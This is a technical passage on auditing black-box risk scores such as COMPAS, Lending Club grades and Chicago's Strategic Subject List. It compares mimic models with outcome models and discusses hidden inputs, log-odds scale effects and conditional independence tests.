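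One possible reason is the scale. Suppose a developer adds up log-odds, starting at −3 and adding 2 for each of two yes-or-no inputs, then publishes the results as probabilities. The scores are 0.05 with neither input, 0.27 with one and 0.73 with both. The second input seems to matter twice as much when the first is present, even though the developer's formula has no interaction. Tan and colleagues converted the Chicago scores before training the mimic, but they chose the conversion to match the outcomes, and the developer may have added up the effects on another scale. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison on more than one scale before reporting an interaction.

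### What a plateau means

The mimics' errors often stop falling well above zero, as they do for COMPAS at about 2 points. This shows only that none of the mimics could predict the black-box model's outputs more accurately from the visible inputs. The black-box model may use an input that is missing from the data. Clerical errors, a change of formula, or an interaction too complex for a random forest to learn from the available records could also keep the errors high.

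An interaction can also be too rare to change the average error much. If it moves the score by two sub-grades for 3% of borrowers, finding it would lower an overall error of 2.50 only to 2.48. That improvement is no bigger than the differences between the best Lending Club mimics, so the auditor should also compare the mimics' errors within the group where the gap appears. A learning curve for the forest also helps. If the error is still falling when the forest is trained on the full file, a forest trained on more data could predict the score better from the same visible inputs.

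An auditor who can query the black-box model supplies every input, which removes much of the ambiguity. *SAILS* (2026) describes a method that moves one input across a short interval, records how much the model's output changes, and fits a generalized additive model (GAM) to those changes using the other inputs. The GAMs can represent interactions between two inputs but not among three. A poor fit may therefore mean that the black box contains more complicated interactions, or that the GAM's curves are not flexible enough.

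### Running the same comparison on the outcomes

An auditor can learn the score's form from the mimics' errors, but has to fit the same series of models to the outcomes to learn whether predicting them requires that form. In the Lending Club data, the linear model, the GAM and the GAM with pairs all predicted default with an AUC of 0.69, and the forest reached 0.68. The curves that cut the mimic's error by a fifth therefore did not improve predictions of default, and the grades seem to have been more complex than ranking these borrowers required.

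The Chicago result looks similar. The forest mimicked the score best but predicted the outcome worst, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.95 for the other models. The Stop-and-Frisk score is linear, but the outcomes may not be. The forest predicted them with an AUC of 0.87, against 0.84 for the linear model, though both figures are uncertain by about 0.02.

AUC is not very sensitive to whether a model is too simple or too complex, because a model can have the wrong functional form and still rank people well. An interaction that affects only a small group also barely changes AUC. An auditor who suspects such an interaction should compare predicted and actual outcome rates in that group.

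### Simplicity that somebody chose

These tests can show that a score is simple, but not that anyone intended it to be. The scores were identical in World B, where the developer chose the age effect, and World C, where a straight-line fit produced it.

In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) explained why they made their Stop-and-Frisk rule simple. They wanted police officers to be able to add up the score in their heads, and they thought a police department was unlikely to adopt an opaque model. They began with a logistic regression on 18 possible reasons for a stop, along with its location, and did not allow any of the 18 to lower the estimated chance of finding a weapon. Without this constraint, several would have lowered it, but the model would have been only marginally better.

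Five reasons had positive coefficients of 2.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which were rounded to 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. With a separate threshold for each area, the rounded rule would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops, compared with 6% for the full model. An auditor who saw only the scores could recover the 3, 1 and 1, but could not tell whether witness reports, one of the reasons with a coefficient of 0.1, had dropped out through rounding or had never been in the data.

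Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, give further reasons to simplify. People can apply a short rule quickly and with little information, they can see the grounds for a decision, and the law sometimes requires that clarity. The researchers tested their method on 165,000 nonviolent-offence cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial, and their rule uses two inputs.

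| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 and over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

The rule performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 inputs. A score that leaves out predictive inputs may therefore perform almost as well as one that includes them, because the inputs it keeps can contain most of the same information.

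The age points come from a logistic regression, although they fall by exactly two from each band to the next, as if somebody had picked them by hand. Jung and colleagues scaled the regression's coefficients so that the largest became 10, then rounded the results to whole numbers. The flat stretch from 31 to 50 also comes from rounding, because the regression had four separate bands there and all four rounded to 2. The researchers chose to round, but nobody decided that a 32-year-old and a 49-year-old should get the same points. By contrast, they set the cap at four missed court dates before fitting anything, by putting everyone with four or more into one category.

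Round thresholds can also mislead, because people act on round numbers. When Chang and colleagues trained GAMs to predict deaths in intensive care, the predicted risk dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They think this is probably because doctors intervene at those values. A developer who fitted a flexible model to such data would produce a score with round thresholds that nobody had chosen.

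The table lists common signs of deliberate simplicity, with an innocent explanation for each and a record that could settle the matter.

| Sign in the score | How it can arise by accident | What to ask the developer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cap, beyond which the score stops rising | The developer had too few people above that value to detect a change | The categories as they stood before fitting |
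| Equal steps | A straight-line fit, or rounding | The coefficients before rounding |
| Round thresholds | Doctors or officials act at round numbers, which changes the outcomes | The list of cut-points and how the developer set them |
| A flat tail | The fitting method penalises changes, in the developer's model or in the auditor's mimic | The method's settings, and average scores in the tail |
| No weight on a predictive input | A correlated input absorbed the effect, or the developer lacked the column | The list of candidate inputs, with reasons for dropping any |

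Lending Club's prospectus is a record of this kind. In it, the company describes its choice to divide the range of assumed default rates, from 0.16% for A1 to 5.53% for G5, into 35 equal intervals, but does not explain why the penalty for credit inquiries starts at four.

Documents can also be out of date or missing. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the only training material for police commanders described version 3 of the score. The material listed an input that version 5 no longer used, the number of arrests alongside other people involved in shootings. In August 2019, when the police told the inspectors that they planned to end the programme, the police had still not received the model from the university team that built it. An auditor has to match each document to the version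 that produced the scores, and may have to ask the model's builder instead of its user.

### The inputs Chicago did not use

The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* page gives the eight inputs to this version of the score: age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation, the recent trend in criminal activity, and separate counts of shootings suffered, assaults suffered, violence arrests, drug arrests and weapons arrests. Tan and colleagues gave their mimic all 16 inputs in the file. It put weight on the eight that the police said they used and none on the other eight, which were also predictive in the outcome model.

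This supports the police's account, and it is a harder test than Stop-and-Frisk because an outside team had built the formula. But a flat curve shows only that the score does not vary with an input once the mimic accounts for the other inputs. The formula could still treat two groups differently through correlated inputs. An input's presence in the formula can also mislead, because the input may hardly matter. The New York Times found that gang affiliation, which is on the official list, barely affected the score. The developers dropped gang affiliation and drug arrests from version 6.

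Race and sex are among the eight unused inputs, and there is evidence that they were left out on purpose. The city states that the algorithm does not use them, and the newspaper, citing the lead researcher, reports that it avoids variables that could discriminate. For the other six, a flat curve in the surrogate model beside a predictive one in the outcome model could mean that the developer deliberately kept the algorithm simple, or that the developer tested those inputs and found that they added nothing.

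The signal in the unused inputs may be partly an artefact of timing. The New York Times noted that the developers kept adjusting the scores, so that somebody with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably have about 20 points more by July. If the audit file counts the same shooting as both an input and the outcome, the outcome model is partly predicting events already recorded in its inputs. An AUC of 0.95 is high enough to make this worth checking. To do so, the auditor would need inputs from before a fixed date and outcomes from after it.

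### The mortgage gap at Lending Club

The outcome model linked mortgages in 2007 and 2008 to extra default risk, which reached about 0.2 in log-odds. The mimic model showed a much smaller increase, which Tan and colleagues interpreted as slow updating.

The prospectus gives this reading some support, because Lending Club could not change its credit policy without the consent of WebBank, the bank that made the loans. It also supports a simpler explanation, which is that home ownership was not an input to the grades. The FICO score is not based on whether somebody owns or rents, and Lending Club generally did not check what borrowers said about their homes. Without that input, the formula would show little effect of mortgages in any year, however often the company updated it.

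The company also left mortgage payments out of the debt-to-income ratio it used to screen applicants, so two borrowers could have the same ratio even if one had a large monthly mortgage payment. That would make mortgage holders riskier than other borrowers with the same ratio, and probably more so during a housing crisis.

Lending Club also had little data early on. Finovate, a financial technology site, counted 1,669 Lending Club loans up to 10 June 2008, none of which had yet gone into default, so the company had no defaults of its own from which to learn that mortgages mattered. The auditor's estimate for those years is uncertain too. If half of these borrowers had mortgages and 15% of each half eventually defaulted, the estimated difference in log-odds between the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.14, so an effect of 0.2 could be due to chance.

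The borrowers may also have changed, because the company tightened its lending criteria during 2008. The mortgage holders it accepted before then may have been more heavily in debt than those it accepted later. An auditor could check this by refitting the outcome model using only borrowers who would have met the September 2008 criteria. If the mortgage effect in the early loans disappears, the change in borrowers is the better explanation, although the smaller sample would also make the effect harder to detect.

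Auditors can use later loans to test whether Lending Club was slow to react. If it was, the mimic's mortgage effect should rise some time after the outcome model's, once the company had seen the defaults. If the grades never took home ownership into account, the mimic's effect should rise only as much as correlated inputs cause it to. The dated versions of the credit policy would show directly whether the company ever added home ownership.

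## Inputs the auditor cannot see

Lending Club's grades seem to have left out home ownership, which the auditor could see. Conversely, a score sometimes uses an input that is missing from the audit data. The mimic model then attributes part of that input's effect to any visible inputs correlated with it.

Suppose a score starts at 0.20 and adds 0.30 for anyone without a job. The audit data have no employment column, but 60% of the youngest people and 20% of the oldest have no job. The mean score is therefore 0.38 for the youngest and 0.26 for the oldest, and the mimic's age curve falls by 0.12 between them. The curve correctly describes how the scores vary with age, but the formula never uses age.

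*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) criticises ProPublica for inferring that COMPAS depends on race from a linear model of its scores. That model depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history. The paper objects that race is correlated with both, so a model can reproduce the scores fairly well by using race even if COMPAS does not. ProPublica's model could still show that scores differ between races among people with similar records, which is why Tan and colleagues include race as an input to their mimic model.

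A mimic can also leave out an input that the black box uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then an explanation of it that used neither. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier if they saw the explanation instead of the classifier itself. They also prove that such an explanation can match every prediction when the remaining inputs are enough to reconstruct the missing ones.

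High fidelity therefore does not show that the audit data are complete. For example, suppose a score depends on whether a defendant was first arrested before the age of 21, and the audit data omit this input. Every 18-year-old defendant meets that condition, so the mimic can include its effect in the estimate for age 18 without any error at that age.

### A correct score leaves no gap

A hidden input changes the mimic's curves, but it doesn't necessarily create a gap, because the outcome model lacks the same input. Let x be the visible inputs, u the hidden one and O the outcome. Suppose the score is exactly right, meaning that S(x, u) = P(O = 1 | x, u) for every combination. The average score among people with the same visible inputs is then

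E[S | x] = Σᵤ P(u | x) P(O = 1 | x, u) = P(O = 1 | x)

The right-hand side is the outcome rate at x. If half of the 18-year-olds have a risk of 0.5 and the other half, who answer yes to a hidden question, have a risk of 0.9, the mean score for the whole group is 0.7 and 70% of the group re-offend. A mimic of the mean score and a model of the outcome rate therefore both give 0.7. They agree however closely the hidden answer is related to age, because both attribute the same amount of its effect to age.

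The score has to be right for every combination of hidden and visible inputs, including visible inputs that the black box ignores. Ordinary calibration is not enough, because a calibrated score can still be too high for younger people and too low for older people.

So on the probability scale, omission alone produces no gap. One possible cause of a gap is that the score gives the hidden input the wrong weight. Suppose a yes adds w to the score but really adds t to the risk, and a share q(x) of people at x answer yes. If the score is otherwise right, then

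gap(x) = (w − t) q(x)

With w = 0.30 and t = 0.20, the gap is 0.05 where half of people answer yes and 0.02 where a fifth do. If the share were the same at every age, the gap would be constant and centring the curves would remove it. To change the shape of the age gap, the hidden input must have the wrong weight and also be more common at some ages than at others. (World D, where the hidden answer did not predict re-offending, is the case t = 0.)

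A change in the relationship between the hidden input and the outcome also creates a gap. Being out of work might have raised the risk by 0.20 when the developer fitted the score but by only 0.05 in a later recession, when many more people lost their jobs. The gap is then 0.15 times the share of people out of work. A rise in unemployment would not create a gap by itself, because the score uses each person's employment status and the average score would rise with the outcome rate.

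The auditor can use the formula to work out how strong a hidden input would have to be to explain a difference in the gap. Suppose the gap is 0.15 larger at one age than at another. If the score overweights a yes by 0.50, the shares answering yes at the two ages would have to differ by 30 percentage points. If it overweights a yes by only 0.10, they would have to differ by 150 points, which is impossible.

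The mimic's errors limit how large w can be. A hidden yes-or-no question leaves a typical error of w√(q(1−q)), which is half of w when half of the people answer yes. If that is the split at some age and the mimic's typical error there is 0.05, w is at most 0.10. The errors set no limit on w when everyone at that age gives the same answer, as with the question about being arrested before 21.

### Averaging on the log-odds scale

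The averaging argument fails if the auditor converts each person's score to log-odds before fitting the mimic. If equal numbers of people score 0.5 and 0.9, their log-odds of 0 and 2.20 average 1.10. But the outcome model fits the overall rate of 0.7, which has log-odds of 0.85. The difference of 0.25 would look like a fault in the score even though the score is perfect.

The table adds older people to this example. Half of each age group answer yes to the hidden question, so the answer is unrelated to age, and the score is right for everyone.

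| | Score if no | Score if yes | Mean score and outcome rate | Mean of the log-odds | Log-odds of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.10 | −0.85 |
| Young | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.10 | +0.85 |

The mimic gives youth an effect of 2.20 and the outcome model gives it 1.69. This difference reflects a property of log-odds that statisticians call noncollapsibility. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) explain in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* that adding an input related to the outcome changes the scale of a logistic model's coefficients, moving them further from zero even if the new input is unrelated to the others. Medical researchers often take a 10% change in a coefficient as a sign of confounding, but Schuster and colleagues show that noncollapsibility alone can produce such a change.

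Leaving out a covariate can greatly change the estimated odds ratio, even in an ideal randomised trial. *Making apples from oranges* gives an example in which the log-odds of the outcome equal a covariate spread evenly between −10 and 10, plus log(10) for people who are treated. Treatment multiplies the odds by 10 at any given value of the covariate, but by only about 1.6 when the covariate is left out, however many people take part.

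A strong hidden input could produce a gap of this kind in the Chicago and Lending Club audits, where Tan and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds, and in the COMPAS audit, where the raw points already rise in line with the log-odds. If the hidden input is unrelated to the visible ones, as in the table, the mimic's curves will be steeper than the outcome model's but slope in the same direction, so such an input would not explain a curve that falls where the outcome model's rises.

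An auditor whose scores are probabilities can avoid the problem by training the mimic with the outcome model's log loss, putting the score where the outcome would go:

−(1/T) Σ [S(xₜ) log P(xₜ) + (1 − S(xₜ)) log(1 − P(xₜ))]

The score enters this formula only as a multiplier, so only the mean score at each x affects the fit. If the score is right, its mean equals the outcome rate, and with enough records the two models will have identical curves, even if the readable form is too simple, because both models then have the same misfit. Software that accepts only yes-or-no outcomes can fit the surrogate to the scores if the auditor enters each record twice, as a yes with weight S and as a no with weight 1 − S. If scores are in points, the auditor first needs to convert them to probabilities, which may remove a real fault.

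### Do the two models make mistakes about the same people?

Tan and colleagues propose a test for missing inputs. If the black box uses an input that is missing from the audit data and helps predict the outcome, the mimic should reproduce scores poorly for the same people whose outcomes the outcome model predicts poorly. The test measures the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors across all records. It doesn't require the models to be readable.

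For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. Two rank-based measures gave similar intervals, 0.10 to 0.14 and 0.08 to 0.10. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's file is probably missing one or more key inputs to COMPAS.

The other three scores had correlations at or near zero. For Lending Club and Stop-and-Frisk, every interval included zero, and neither Pearson interval went above 0.03. Chicago's Pearson interval ran from 0.00 to 0.01. Its rank-based intervals lay just above zero, starting at 0.01, which Tan and colleagues treat as little evidence of a missing input.

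The Stop-and-Frisk result adds nothing because that mimic reproduced the scores exactly and had no errors to correlate. The Lending Club result is more informative because its mimics were typically wrong by about 2.5 sub-grades, so they were missing part of the formula. But the size of their errors was unrelated to the size of the outcome model's errors. Either the missing part did little to predict default, or the test failed to detect it.

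The test cannot detect a hidden input that changes scores but does not predict the outcome, such as the question in World D. Auditors would particularly want to find this kind of input.

A positive result also does not show that the hidden input caused the gap. If the score gives a predictive hidden input exactly the right weight, the surrogate and outcome models both lack the same information and their errors are related, but there is no gap on the probability scale. The COMPAS result is evidence that something is missing from the file, but much weaker evidence about why the curves differ at any particular age.

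### A false alarm from the size of the errors

The sizes of the two models' errors can be correlated even when no input is missing from both models. Suppose an audit file contains two groups of equal size, with outcome rates of 0.5 and 0.1, and the outcome model predicts these rates correctly. Its error in the first group is always 0.5, because everyone's outcome is 0 or 1. Its error in the second group is 0.1 for nine people in ten and 0.9 for the tenth, which averages 0.18.

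The mimic is wrong by 2 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, too high as often as too low, for reasons unrelated to re-offending. Both models have larger errors in the first group, so the sizes of their errors correlate at about 0.69. An auditor would conclude that the file lacks an important predictor, although the outcome model already has the exact risk for each group.

A much weaker pattern would produce the COMPAS result. For example, two groups could have outcome rates of 0.5 and 0.2, with bell-shaped mimic errors that are typically 2.3 points in the first group and 1.6 in the second. The typical error overall is then 2.0 points, as for COMPAS, and the error sizes correlate at about 0.11. This pattern is plausible because the lowest COMPAS score is 1, which leaves less room for error among people with low scores.

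Comparing only the sizes of the two models' errors can also miss a hidden input that predicts the outcome. When half of the 18-year-olds score 0.5 and half score 0.9, the mimic predicts 0.7 and is wrong by 0.2 for all of them. Because the size of its error is constant, it cannot correlate with anything. The sign of the error does vary, though, and people whom the mimic underestimates re-offend more often than the outcome model predicts, so the two models' signed errors correlate at 0.44.

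### Testing with signed errors

The missing-input test checks whether the score and the outcome are conditionally independent given the visible inputs. Conditional independence here means that, among people with the same visible inputs, knowing someone's score does not help predict their outcome.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, give an example with the same flaw as the two groups above. They draw three independent random numbers, Z, N₁ and N₂, from a bell curve, and set X = Z·N₁ and Y = Z·N₂. Once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. The best prediction of each from Z is zero, so the prediction errors are X and Y themselves. Both errors tend to be large when Z is far from zero, so their sizes correlate at about 0.39. But their signs are unrelated, so the average of X times Y is zero.

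The test that Shah and Peters propose, the generalised covariance measure, therefore keeps the signs. For an audit, it multiplies the mimic's error for each person by the outcome model's error for the same person:

Rᵢ = (Sᵢ − Ŝᵢ)(Oᵢ − Pᵢ)

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here n is the number of people, Ŝᵢ is the mimic's estimate of person i's score, and Pᵢ is the outcome model's probability. If the score and the outcome are conditionally independent and the models are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The score's units cancel out, so the auditor can use COMPAS points without rescaling them.

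In the example of the two groups with outcome rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the products average zero, so the false alarm disappears. For the 18-year-olds who score 0.5 or 0.9, the average product is 0.04, and a sample of 100 people would give a T of about 4.9. If the score goes down for an answer that raises the risk, T would be negative, so the auditor should check for large negative values as well as large positive ones.

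The test can work with imperfect models. If both models are slightly wrong about the same people, the resulting error in T depends on the product of their errors, which is much smaller than either one. Shah and Peters require the product of the two models' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages, to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 records, if each model's estimates are off by 0.1 standard deviations of its residuals, T could shift by about 1 if the two sets of errors lined up perfectly. If the estimates were off by 0.05, the shift would be at most about 0.25.

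The two models are more likely to make the same mistakes when both are GAMs, since they may leave out the same interaction. In the invented county, 60% of young people with many earlier offences re-offend, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose the score is exactly right and the auditor fits both models by least squares without interactions. Both will be too low by 0.1 for the high-risk group and for older people with few offences, and too high by 0.1 for everyone else. Their signed errors correlate at 0.23, and with 6,000 records T is about 18, even though there is no hidden input. For this test, the auditor should use the most accurate models available, such as random forests, instead of the readable GAMs.

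*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces the false alarms of such tests mainly to errors in the regressions. The paper studies a kernel test, which is related to the signed-error test but more flexible, because it can look for dependence in particular regions of the data. In one simulation, the kernel test raised false alarms in 21% of runs when it looked for dependence along the same input that the regressions had to fit, and in 10% when it used a different input. Tuning the test to detect more real dependence could increase false alarms, because the tuning picked up patterns that the regressions had failed to fit. Using separate records for fitting and testing does not solve the problem.

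He and colleagues also show that the plain signed-error test misses dependence that averages to zero. In their example, the correlation between the errors follows a sine wave, positive over some ranges of the visible input and negative over others. The test could miss dependence in a similar way in an audit if a score treats a hidden answer as a sign of risk at every age, when it raises the risk for young people and lowers it for old ones. Calculating T separately for age groups chosen in advance would reveal this.

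### Why every such test needs an assumption

Shah and Peters prove that these difficulties are unavoidable. Suppose that, at a given sample size, a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the two quantities are conditionally independent. Then it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally dependent, so it has no power against any alternative.

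He and colleagues illustrate the reason with a variable whose thirtieth decimal place affects two others. In an audit, this would be like a score and a re-offending rate that both depended on the thirtieth decimal place of a person's age. The two would rise and fall together among people who seemed to be the same age, as if they shared a hidden input, even though age is in the file. The proof similarly stores one variable in the distant decimal places of another. For any case of real dependence, this produces a conditionally independent case that looks almost identical.

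An auditor can reasonably assume that risk does not depend on the thirtieth decimal place of age. The theorem implies that the test needs some assumption of this kind and is only as reliable as that assumption. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists several that make testing possible, such as knowing the distribution of one quantity given the visible inputs, or assuming that this distribution changes smoothly. The signed-error test relies on the two models estimating the averages well enough.

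Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. For each distribution, their false-alarm rate eventually settles at 5%, but the guarantee doesn't give a sample size that is large enough for all distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that no test with this weaker guarantee can eventually detect every kind of dependence, and that for any such test there are dependent distributions that it detects barely more than 5% of the time. But Sutherland also constructs a test that detects every dependent distribution more than 5% of the time and is eventually certain to detect any dependence above a chosen strength.

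The impossibility results apply to continuous visible inputs. If the inputs are discrete, such as age in whole years and number of earlier offences, the auditor can test within each combination of values, and Sutherland proves that reliable tests then exist. This helps only when several people share a combination. In a file of 6,172 people with six inputs, many combinations may contain only one person. The auditor then has to group similar people, which again assumes that they have similar scores and risks.

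### Swapping predictions between similar people

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test, which needs no regressions, for whether human experts use information that is missing from an algorithm's inputs. An auditor can apply the same test to a black box by replacing the expert's predictions with the black box's scores.

The test, called ExpertTest, finds L pairs of cases whose visible inputs are as similar as possible. It then randomly swaps or keeps the two predictions in each pair, with equal probability, and measures how well the resulting set of predictions fits the outcomes. It repeats this random swapping K times. If the predictions contain no information beyond the visible inputs, swapping them between cases with identical visible inputs should improve the fit as often as it worsens it. The p-value is roughly the share of the swapped sets that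 fit the outcomes at least as well as the original predictions.

With squared error as the measure of fit, swapping the predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ of two people with outcomes y₁ and y₂ raises the total error by

2(y₁ − y₂)(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

This is positive if the person with the higher prediction also had the worse outcome. Like the signed-error test, ExpertTest therefore uses the signs of the differences, and large errors in one group cannot cause a false alarm when the pairs match exactly. It also cannot detect a hidden input that does not predict the outcome, so it would miss World D.

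Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. The doctors' decisions were correct in 55% of cases, compared with 60% for admitting everyone with a score above 1 and 79% for admitting everyone with a score above 7.

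The doctors still knew something that the score did not include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the two decisions made them fit the outcomes worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the other 956, the swap made no difference because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, a split at least this lopsided in their favour would occur less than once in a billion trials. The published p-value is below 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give. The doctors may have known which patients took blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely and is not part of the score.

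A black box could likewise predict poorly overall and still use a valuable hidden input, so its accuracy does not show whether it uses one. The follow-up paper *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives a way to measure the value of the extra information. It calculates the covariance between prediction and outcome within a group of people whom an algorithm cannot tell apart. Using the prediction can reduce the mean squared error by at least four times the square of that covariance, apart from a small approximation error. For the 18-year-olds with scores of 0.5 and 0.9, the covariance is 0.04, which guarantees a reduction of only 0.0064. The error actually falls by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.17.

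Real files often have too few identical pairs. In the hospital data, using all 1,808 possible pairs meant accepting 265 that did not match exactly. Alur and colleagues show that the chance of a false alarm at level α is then at most

α + (1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ) + 1/(K + 1)

ε measures how far the chance of a swap should have been from one half in the worst-matched pair. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle term is already 0.095. The true rate may be far below this upper limit, but the limit shows why an auditor should prefer a few hundred exact pairs to thousands of approximate ones. Alur and colleagues warn that the method does not extend naturally to files with many inputs, where close matches are rare.

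### When predictions affect outcomes

ExpertTest assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to a setting where the purpose is to change the outcome. Georgia State University had run a trial in which advisers met students regularly and could see an algorithm's warnings about the students' progress. The paper replaced the expert's prediction with the adviser's action, such as recommending a schedule, and tested whether actions and later results were related among students with similar administrative records.

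After cleaning, the data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Advisers chose from 20 types of action. After a correction for multiple tests, five of these were significantly related to grades or to returning the next term. The researchers tested for worse results as well as better ones because an adviser might help a student who was already in trouble. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning. The other three, which included correcting a schedule and discussing problems with progress, were associated with lower grades.

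The five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of all actions were plausibly targeted with information the algorithm lacked. The estimate is generous because it counts every action of a significant type. The corrected p-values were between 0.040 and 0.050, and the students in each pair were similar but not identical.

The researchers acknowledge other explanations for the results. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably intend to come back anyway. Advice associated with lower grades may have done harm, or advisers may have given it to students with problems that the records do not show. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes cannot distinguish skilled targeting from every alternative, because different causal processes can produce the same data. For more evidence, they read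 1,594 comments that advisers had written about their meetings.

Auditors of risk scores face the same problem when officials act on the scores. Suppose two defendants have the same visible inputs, but a hidden question that does not predict re-offending gives one of them a higher score. If a judge detains that person for longer, they have less opportunity to re-offend, so the higher score goes with a lower re-offending rate. In another dataset, the same effect could hide the link between re-offending and a hidden input that does predict it. To check for this, the auditor needs to know what the judge decided after seeing each score, and can then repeat the test among people released at about the same time.

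## The COMPAS gaps, tested explanation by explanation

Tan and colleagues found three gaps in COMPAS besides the one at ages 18 and 19, where the scores are low and the recorded risk is highest. The two curves separate again above age 70. For race, the mimic model adds more risk for African Americans, and subtracts more for white defendants, than the outcomes warrant. For sex, the mimic model rates women as riskier than men with the same other inputs, while the outcome model rates men as riskier.

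### Why the scores are hard to copy

None of the mimic models got the typical error clearly below 2 points on the 1–10 scale. The linear model's error was 2.11. Allowing nonlinear effects, as the GAM does, lowered it slightly to 2.01. Adding interactions lowered it only to 2.00, a change well within the margin of about 0.05. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) later reported errors of 2.11 and 2.12 for two other kinds of flexible model on the same scores.

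Tan and colleagues blame the error more on missing inputs than on a shortage of records, because the number of records made little difference. The error was 2.1 points with 1,000 people in the training data, 2.0 with the normal training set and 1.98 with 3,000 people added to that set.

These figures allow a rough forecast of what unlimited records would achieve. The normal training set has about 4,300 people (70% of 6,172). If the part of the squared error that comes from having too few records shrinks in proportion to 1/n, all three figures fit the curve

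squared error = 3.84 + 568/n

The typical error would then level off at √3.84, or 1.96 points. If that part shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, the error would level off at about 1.91 points. Either way, more records of the same kind would reduce the error by at most about a tenth of a point.

So missing inputs are a good explanation of why the scores are hard to copy, but they don't necessarily explain the gaps. A hidden input that COMPAS weighted correctly would leave no gap on the probability scale, so each gap needs its own evidence.

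### What the public file lacks

Rudin and colleagues object that nobody can learn how COMPAS depends on age from a few public columns. The company that makes COMPAS combines questionnaire answers into subscales and adds the subscales to two age terms. Its documentation gives the raw score for violence as

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

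The weights are secret. The company converts the raw score to the 1–10 scale by comparing it with a local population. The general score, which Tan and colleagues audited, uses different subscales. Rudin and colleagues added probation records from the county clerk to ProPublica's data and counted how many items they could reconstruct.

| Subscale | Items available | Score that uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
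| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | General and violence |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence |

Even this enlarged file lacks 22 of the 26 items in the general score's subscales. Rudin and colleagues think the earlier audit probably chose the right form of model, with one curve per input, but that its age curve may have absorbed the effects of missing answers.

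So the mimic's dip at 18 does not show that the formula subtracts points for being a teenager. But the gap remains whatever the formula is, because it compares the scores that people of a given age receive with what they go on to do.

### Tracing the lower edge

Rudin and colleagues found a way to estimate the age term without the missing answers. According to the documentation, only current age and age at first arrest can lower a score. For someone with no earlier arrest, the two ages are equal, and age at first arrest has the least risky value it can take. If that person also has the lowest possible value on every subscale, only age contributes to the score, and nobody of the same age can score lower. An auditor can therefore plot everyone's raw score against age and trace the bottom edge of the points. The height of that edge at each age is the age term.

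The method needs three assumptions.

- For most ages, the file contains at least one person with no earlier arrest and the lowest value on every subscale.
- The inputs add up, without interactions.
- No input apart from the two ages can lower a score.

Hidden inputs do no harm under these assumptions, even if they are related to age, because the people on the edge have the lowest value on all of them. Rudin and colleagues could confirm the first assumption for criminal involvement, for which they had every item, and could roughly confirm it for violence and noncompliance. They could not check it for substance abuse or for vocation and education.

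The edge bends, whereas it would be straight if the documentation were right. For the general score, it falls by 0.056 raw points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The bend is sharper for the violence score, where the edge falls by 0.205 points a year until nearly 22 and by 0.070 from then until 34. The researchers fitted these lines to about 100 people for each score, after removing fewer than ten whose recorded ages looked wrong.

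The missing answers could still have produced the bend if the first assumption fails among young people. Suppose the formula subtracts 0.04 points for every year of age, but everybody under 25 gets at least 0.2 points from the vocational questions because few of them have much work history. The edge would be 0.2 too high below 25, and a fitted curve would fall too steeply in the early twenties, even though the formula is linear in age. Rudin and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that COMPAS might use age linearly and still produce scores that depend on it nonlinearly. Among the mimic models, the GAM had slightly lower error than the linear model, which also suggests a bend somewhere, but the missing answers could have caused that too.

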